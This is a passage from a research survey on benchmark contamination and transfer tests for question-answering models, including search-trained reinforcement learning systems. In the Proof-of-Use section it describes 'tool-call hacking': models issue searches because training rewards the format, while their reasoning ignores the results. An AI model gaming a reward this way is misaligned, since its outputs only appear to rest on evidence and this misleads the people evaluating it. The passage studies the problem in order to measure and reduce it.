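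Three annotators compared 1,000 test questions from Natural Questions and 1,000 from TriviaQA with training questions that had similar answers. In Natural Questions, 32.5% of the test questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set, and in TriviaQA 33.6% did. Most paraphrases differed by only one or two words, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". The answers to 63.6% of test questions in Natural Questions and 71.7% in TriviaQA were also answers to training questions.

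The table gives exact match (EM) on Natural Questions. BART and T5-11B are language models that answer from memory, while Fusion-in-Decoder reads 100 retrieved passages. The lookup program returns the answer to the most similar training question.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
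| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART did no better than the lookup program and got almost nothing right when both the question and the answer were new. Some of the drop across the columns occurs because answers that appear only once tend to be obscure. But the lookup program still scores 26.7, even though it can answer a new question only when the answer happens to match an old one.

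These figures describe in-distribution scores, but they matter for transfer because instruction tuning data can include the dataset used to test transfer. If developers include the Natural Questions training set and leave out its test set, the model has still seen paraphrases of about a third of the test questions.

### Searching the training text

If a language model's training text is public, researchers can search it for test items. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index for finding exact strings in 46 terabytes of text. For each test item, they took every 50-character piece that begins at the start of a word and computed the share of pieces that occur in that text. They called an item "dirty" if the share was at least 80%.

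Of 1,000 SQuAD items, 2.8% were contaminated in the Pile, a collection with text up to 2020, and 40.1% in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages up to 2022. The rates were 2.7% and 33.0% in two web crawls from early 2025. Exposure can therefore depend heavily on which pages a crawl includes. Natural Questions and TriviaQA were not among the 24 benchmarks checked.

For reading comprehension datasets, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage and not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so any page that copies the article makes an item dirty. The 40.1% is evidence of exposure to the passages, but the share of questions that appear with their answers could be far lower. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that the same distinction mattered when it searched for shared runs of 13 words. Nine of its twelve test sets matched on under 0.3% of items.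 BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about passages, was one of the three exceptions, but the matches were in the passages and did not reveal answers.

Exact matching also misses paraphrases and translations, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges about its own filter. That report found overlap in at most 0.026% of the documents in any of its sources. This is only partly reassuring, because a single document can contain a whole test set.

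Scores during training are an even less reliable warning. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that its model's training data contained questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The model's developers had followed its benchmark scores throughout the last phase of pretraining and seen no sudden jump on GPQA. They learned of the problem only after other people inspected the published data.

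When a model's training text is secret, researchers can at least test whether it answers the questions without a passage. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, tested this way, gave a reference answer to 90.8% of TriviaQA questions and 57.0% of Natural Questions. The test doesn't show whether the model had seen the questions or had learned the facts elsewhere. Either way, GPT-5.2 needs a passage for so few TriviaQA questions that the dataset can show very little about how well it reads.

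### Transfer tests of models that search

Researchers now often use the transfer test for language models that learn to use a search engine through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a question, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. As with earlier training methods, the argument is that if the model also improves on datasets it didn't train on, it has learned a general skill.

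*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA together and tested them on five other datasets. The model can search Wikipedia at any point in its reasoning, more than once if needed, and each query returns three passages. It is rewarded only when its final answer exactly matches the reference. The training loss excludes the retrieved passages, so the model doesn't learn to generate them.

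They also trained the same models on the same questions without a search engine. The table compares training with and without search for the instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. In the third column, an untrained model receives the results of one search. All scores are EM.

| Dataset | No search, untrained | No search, trained | One search, untrained | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
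| Natural Questions (training) | 13.4 | 27.0 | 34.9 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA (training) | 18.3 | 23.7 | 29.9 | 37.0 |
| TriviaQA | 40.8 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| PopQA | 14.0 | 19.9 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.0 | 29.2 | 23.5 | 41.4 |
| MuSiQue | 3.1 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 14.6 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 29.3 | 20.8 | 36.8 |
| Average of the last five | 19.0 | 27.9 | 29.6 | 38.7 |

Training raised the average score on the five transfer datasets by 9.1 points for the model with search and by 8.9 points for the model without it. Because these gains are nearly equal, the average alone can't show that the model became better at searching or at using what it found. The results for individual datasets are more informative. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions need several facts, training raised the score by 17.9 points with search and 4.2 without. On TriviaQA, it raised the score by 2.5 points with search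 and 12.9 without.

The comparison is imperfect because Search-R1 can search several times, while the untrained model gets only one search. When training started from the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one, Search-R1 reached a higher transfer average of 42.1, and training without search again gave 27.9.

### Better recall and better formatting

Training without a search engine can't teach a model to use retrieved evidence, so its gains must come from something else. Ma and Hewitt's experiments suggest that much of the gain comes from formatting. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning, without passages, and tested it on Natural Questions. EM rose by 12.2 points, from 6.0 to 18.2. They also had a second model extract the answer from each response and checked whether it contained a reference answer. By this more lenient measure, the gain was only 4.2 points,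 from 30.7 to 34.9, so most of the rise in EM came from stating answers in the expected form.

Recall can also improve. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer immediately from memory and removed every test question about a fact that also occurred in training. A language model judged the answers by meaning, so formatting mattered less. On Natural Questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, the model family and size in the table above, rose from 21.4% to 34.1%. Training on one dataset also raised accuracy on the others, except in combinations that involved SimpleQA, a set of very difficult questions.

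The models could apparently produce many of these answers before training. After training, one or two attempts were often as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 attempts had been before. Reinforcement learning had raised *k* in the formula above.

A gain on the transfer datasets when the model is given no passage shows that this kind of test can reward something other than reading. It does not show whether the model would follow a passage that reported an unfamiliar fact.

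Contamination could make such gains larger. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies Qwen2.5 models that improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were weak or incorrect. It reports evidence that the models had already seen the benchmarks, and introduces a generator of new arithmetic problems to avoid contamination. The study didn't test question answering, but much of the work on models that use search starts from the same model family.

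### Rewarding the use of evidence

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to make models depend on what they retrieve. They describe a failure called tool-call hacking, in which a model searches because training rewards correctly formatted searches, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the results.

Their method gives each retrieved text a number. Before each further step, the model must declare whether the last results were helpful and cite the ones it will use. One reward checks whether the citations are valid. Another checks whether the declaration responds to the content. If the model declared the results helpful, a program replaces the cited texts with unrelated ones and measures the probability of "yes" again:

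reward = q − q′

q is the probability with the real texts, and q′ is the probability with the replacements. A model whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 gets a reward of 0.6, and one whose probability stays the same gets no reward. If the model labeled the results unhelpful, the program instead inserts a plausible relevant text and rewards an increase in the probability. A third reward depends on whether the cited texts support the final answer and, later in training, increasingly on whether the answer is correct.

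Proof-of-Use trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and tested it on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, MuSiQue, PopQA and Bamboogle. The main baseline had the same search tools but was rewarded only for format and correct answers. Average F1 on the five transfer datasets was 55.5 for Proof-of-Use and 51.4 for the baseline. On the two training datasets the averages were 61.6 and 55.8, so the gain was somewhat larger there than on the transfer datasets.

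These scores are ambiguous in the same way as Search-R1's, and there is no version trained without search to help resolve the ambiguity. Proof-of-Use was also first trained to imitate solutions written by GPT-5, which could have improved its reasoning in general. Both models could search the live web. TriviaQA's questions are especially exposed there because they came from trivia websites, so a search may find a question with its answer.

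The tests on biomedical questions are better evidence. Without search, the untrained model scored only 13.5 on BioASQ, so it could recall few of the answers. With a biomedical search tool that neither model had used in training, Proof-of-Use scored 45.6 and the comparison model 37.1.

Ma and colleagues also replaced the results of a search with the single word "content". The original version of the comparison model carried on as if it had found information, while Proof-of-Use declared the result unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues say this was typical but give only one example. The reward also directly trains the model to declare whether a result is helpful. A model could learn to do this correctly and still take its final answer from memory, since a remembered answer often agrees with the cited text.

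### Current models with the evidence removed

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models more systematically, using BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches. It counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. Without tools, six recent models solved between 19.7% and 44.5% of the questions. The study then gave the models a search engine over a fixed collection of documents, with everything that supported the right answers removed. The average fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it.

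They conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm guesses from memory. Other measurements support this. More than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The fall to 6.2% can also be read as showing that the search results influenced the models, even if not in a useful way. A model that answered from memory regardless of the results would have kept its 26.1%, but these models abandoned many correct answers when they found no support. The experiment also doesn't measure the shortcuts that earlier work found in SQuAD models. A model that uses a retrieved passage could still follow the nearest-name rule.

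### New questions and closed-book filters

The most direct remedy is to write questions about facts that didn't exist when the model was trained. *LiveBrowseComp* did this with 335 questions that depend on little-known events from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both.

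Such questions take a lot of work. Three people had to try each one for 30 minutes, and the researchers rejected it if anyone succeeded. For the questions they kept, this check alone took about 500 hours. Other people wrote the questions, traced the evidence and looked for alternative answers. Questions for a transfer test could be much easier to write, since they need only be new. Miller and colleagues' procedure for repeating SQuAD's collection would work on news articles from the past month. But the questions stop being new once later models train on them, and a method tested on last year's set can't be compared directly with one tested on this year's.

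Filtering an old dataset to remove the questions that models can answer without help takes less work than building a new one. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, gave 1,604 questions to three language models without the files and removed the 190 that several of them answered correctly. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) started with 4,125 questions and removed the 256 that their main model answered without choosing to search. This filter is weaker, because a model may search for an answer it already knows. They also chose an older model to write the final answers, partly because newer ones might have seen the test questions.

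This kind of filter works only for the models used to build it, and a later model may have memorized more. A test of a robustness method should filter with both the baseline and the model trained with the method, since training can improve recall. Removing only the questions that the baseline can answer from memory would leave in those that the trained model has learned to recall, and its correct answers to them would be counted as better reading.

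### Altered passages

Researchers can also change the passage so that memory gives the wrong answer. For example, the overlap study includes a question from Natural Questions about who led the conquest of the Incas. If researchers replace "Francisco Pizarro" with an invented name throughout the passage, a model that uses the passage will answer with the invented name, while one that relies on memory will answer "Pizarro". The share of each kind of answer directly measures how much the model depends on the passage.

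A program can do this easily, but a model that answers "Pizarro" may have read the passage correctly and judged it wrong because it noticed the contradiction. The instructions should therefore specify that the correct answer is the one given in the passage, even if it is false. Other details in the passage, such as dates or family members that fit only Pizarro, can also reveal the change.

The nearest-name rule still works after an invented name replaces the true one, as it does on Kehelella and Dutta's altered passages. To test for both memory and the rule, the passage also needs an added sentence like Jia and Liang's, with a wrong name closer to the question's words. If the model then answers with the true name, that indicates memory; the name in the added sentence indicates the rule, and the invented name indicates reading the passage.

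### Planted shortcuts

With natural datasets, nobody knows all the shortcuts a model could have learned. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut in the training data and deciding where it works. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to step-by-step calculation rather than reading comprehension. It compares an ordinary model, which reads everything it has written so far, with a recursive model, which solves each part of a problem in a separate context and passes on only the result.

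One of their expressions is add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. If every training problem ended by adding 0, the result of the inner step would always equal the final answer, and a model could copy it. On the problem above, copying would give 6 instead of 7.

The paper explains why a learner might prefer to copy. It assumes that learning picks the rule with the shortest description among those that fit the training data. If the correct rule takes L bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error on new data of the same kind is at most

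(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

where n is the number of training examples. With L = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.7%. It applies to whichever rule the learner picks, so copying can satisfy it and still fail on every problem that ends by adding 1. In the paper's experiments, the ordinary model caught up with the recursive one on data like the training data, given enough examples, but collapsed on calculations only modestly longer than those in training.

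The recursive model avoids the shortcut because it isn't given the text that contains the shortcut. This solution is hard to apply to reading comprehension, where the words around an answer are also the evidence for it. The experimental design is easier to apply, and Ko and colleagues came close to it when they trained BERT only on questions whose answer was in the first sentence.

A fuller version could check the transfer test itself by adding a made-up marker word before the answer in 90% of SQuAD's training passages and before a wrong name in the rest. Researchers would then make three copies of NewsQA in which the marker comes before the answer 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Under the two-group formula, a method that reduces reliance on the marker should have transfer gains of 0.1G − 0.9L, 0.5G − 0.5L and 0.9G − 0.1L on the three copies. A method that only improves recall or formatting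 should gain about the same on all three.

Since the marker is invented, no model can have learned it in pretraining. But a model that has memorized an answer can give it without using the marker or the passage, so the closed-book filter is still necessary. The marker is also less realistic than the shortcuts that SQuAD already contains. It is easier to learn than word distance, and probably easier to unlearn, so a method that stops a model from relying on the marker may still fail on those shortcuts.
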